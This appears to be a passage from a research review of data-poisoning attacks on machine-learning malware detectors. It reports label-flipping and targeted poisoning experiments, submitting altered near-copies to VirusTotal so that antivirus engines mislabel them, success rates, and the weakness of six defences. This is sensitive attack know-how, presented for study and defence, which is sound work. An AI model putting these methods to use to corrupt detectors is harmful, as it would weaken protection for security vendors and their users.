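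| Detector | No poison | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, Drebin | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Lan and colleagues give the amount of poisoning as a percentage of the harmless training apps, but their app counts match percentages of the whole training set. The 20 percent setting therefore relabels about 40 percent of the harmless apps. Even then, boosted trees lost only about 5 percentage points, probably because most harmless apps still had the correct label. The linear SVM lost 35 points. The researchers chose the apps at random, so an attacker who selected them carefully might do more damage by relabeling the same number.

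Poisoning also increased false alarms, which a rival or vandal might want. When Lan and colleagues held the detection rate at 95 percent, the linear SVM's false positive rate rose from 1.7 percent without poison to 6.0 percent with 10 percent poison, and the boosted trees' rate rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

A targeted attack needed far less poisoned data than an attack on overall accuracy. Lan and colleagues added five slightly changed versions of the TikTok app to the training data, all labelled malicious. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, this was enough for the boosted-tree detector to flag the real TikTok app in all ten runs, while its overall detection rate hardly changed. At a stricter rate of 0.1 percent, five versions never succeeded against this detector and 50 succeeded in half of the runs. Relabelling about 3,290 apps lowered the detector's overall detection rate by only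 2.4 points. This difference in the amount of poisoned data needed may explain the preference for narrow attacks just as well as any reason researchers give.

### Testing the assumption on Windows malware

*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, from September 2026, tests the effect of labelling malicious Windows files as harmless and harmless ones as malicious. The researchers collected 120,573 malicious and 120,497 harmless files and used 70 percent of them for training. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets that every detector had classified correctly, and made up to 100 altered copies of each. Antivirus engines gave these copies the wrong label, but the copies remained similar to the original in the features that a learned detector uses. The researchers then retrained eight detectors, which used six kinds of features in total.

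With labels from 13 engines, the poisoned detectors misclassified the original, unaltered targets 92.08 percent of the time on average. The poison for each target made up 0.06 percent of the combined set, but the researchers added poison for all 60 targets at once, for a total of 3.711 percent. With five copies per target, or 0.22 percent in total, the attack succeeded 56.25 percent of the time.

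Poisoning barely changed overall accuracy. The eight detectors' average F1 score was 97.43 percent without poison and fell by at most 0.15 percentage points with it. Each poisoned score is an average over five poisoning budgets, so the fall at the largest budget may have been somewhat greater.

Six defences did little to stop the attack. Removing the training files with the most suspicious losses worked best, but the attack's average success rate was still 82.14 percent. With Deep Partition Aggregation it was 86.38 percent, although this was a weak test of the method because a vote over five slices can certify at most two changes, and the attacker added up to 100 files per target.

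This is targeted poisoning, so it doesn't show that an attacker can lower a detector's accuracy in general. It does show that an attacker may be able to influence labels without access to the vendor's systems. How far that holds in practice depends on what happened when the researchers submitted files to VirusTotal:

- For 30 altered harmless files, the average number of engines that raised an alarm rose from 0 to 25.90. Developers commonly treat a file as malicious when about ten engines flag it, so these files would probably have received false labels.
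- For 30 altered malicious files, the average fell from 52.40 to 29.43, which is still far above ten. The researchers did not show that they could get VirusTotal's engines as a whole to treat malware as harmless.

A file counted as malicious if any one of the 13 engines flagged it, which also made false alarms easier to produce than missed malware. Even so, the attack succeeded more often on malicious targets (96.66 percent) than on harmless ones (87.50 percent). The researchers suspect that the harmless files needed larger alterations, which made the copies less similar to their originals.

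All these results assume that the victim collects the submitted files. A vendor that records where files come from, limits near-identical copies or scans files again later might discard many of the submitted files, but the researchers did not test such a vendor. The objection about labels therefore remains strong for a malware author who wants malware labelled harmless, but is much weaker for a rival or vandal who wants harmless files labelled malicious.

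### Real files and feature values

Attackers also have to turn crafted feature values into real files, a problem that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left open in 2012. Lan and colleagues list five attacks that lower accuracy, none of which altered real files. Three changed only feature values, and the other two only flipped labels.

This may explain why realistic tests of indiscriminate poisoning are rare, but it doesn't explain why backdoors are popular. As Yang and colleagues point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, malware with a trigger must still run and do its harmful work. A file used only as training data doesn't have to run at all. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* therefore did not require its altered copies to keep working, although it kept the file format valid so that detectors could still compute normal features.

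MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a real case in which security vendors labelled files that didn't run. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many similar samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the samples were variants of one file, made with a tool that rewrites code. An early version of the ATLAS entry, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, says several vendors classified the variants as that ransomware family even though most of the variants wouldn't run.

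The early entry also describes the variants as poisoning the data that learned models use to recognise this family, but it is unclear whether any detector became less accurate. The variants came from real ransomware and were given its label, so they resemble the correctly labelled, altered malware that did little damage in the retraining experiments. The case shows that someone could get non-working files into a shared collection, but it doesn't establish what the sender wanted.

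### Private models and very large training sets

Antivirus companies usually train their own detectors and keep the data and models private. Severi and colleagues describe these companies as risk-averse and say that even those that rent hardware keep full control of the training software. An attacker therefore has to rely on a stand-in model, and outside researchers can't check whether the poison would work on the real product.

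Vendors' secrecy hinders backdoor attackers too, so it can't by itself explain the preference for backdoors. The attacker in *Jigsaw Puzzle* can compute a trigger on public data and hope it also works on the vendor's model. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, because the poison consists of near-copies of the target with the wrong label.

The size of commercial training sets is probably a greater obstacle to indiscriminate poisoning. Severi and colleagues estimate that a satisfactory detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. To poison a clean set of 50 million files at a budget of 1 percent, an attacker would need the vendor to collect and keep 500,000 poisoned files. A targeted attack is easier because the poison only has to outweigh the genuine files near the target. The number of poisoned files it needs may therefore grow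 much more slowly than the training set, although neither study of antivirus labels tested this on a commercial scale.

In work on images, Yu and Sakuma consider attacks that perturb training sets to lower overall accuracy harder to carry out than backdoors and targeted attacks, because the attacker has to cause errors on unspecified inputs without a trigger. Antivirus companies may also combine shared files with smaller sets they have checked themselves, which would give them some clean data to compare against.

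### Ageing data and noisy labels

Detectors become less accurate even without an attacker, because new malware differs from the malware in the training data. Antivirus engines also assign conflicting labels and sometimes change them. This variation probably discourages research on small losses of accuracy, since they are hard to attribute to poison. A backdoor is easier to measure, because researchers can add the trigger to a set of malicious files and count how many the detector misses.

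In experiments by Lan and colleagues, a neural network detected 54.9 percent of malware without poison and 43.3 percent with 1 percent poison, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. But the standard deviation across the ten data splits was 13.5 points in both cases. For all five detectors, the average drop with 1 percent poison was smaller than the standard deviation without poison. Averaging over ten splits makes a real effect easier to see, but a vendor that trains its detector once would have trouble telling such a drop from ordinary variation.

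The noise that makes the effect hard for researchers to measure also makes it hard for vendors to notice, which gives an attacker some cover. Because data ages, vendors also have to retrain regularly on newly collected files, and this creates new opportunities for poisoning. One of the five accuracy attacks in the list, by McFadden and colleagues in 2024, exploits this retraining by adding false labels during active learning, in which the detector selects the new files that most need a label.

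Some vendors also use a separate tool, called a drift detector, to identify when new files no longer resemble the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied poisoning against drift detectors and malware classifiers together, and found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the detector. Nearly all the experiments described so far poison only a classifier, so they may misjudge the damage to a system that uses both.
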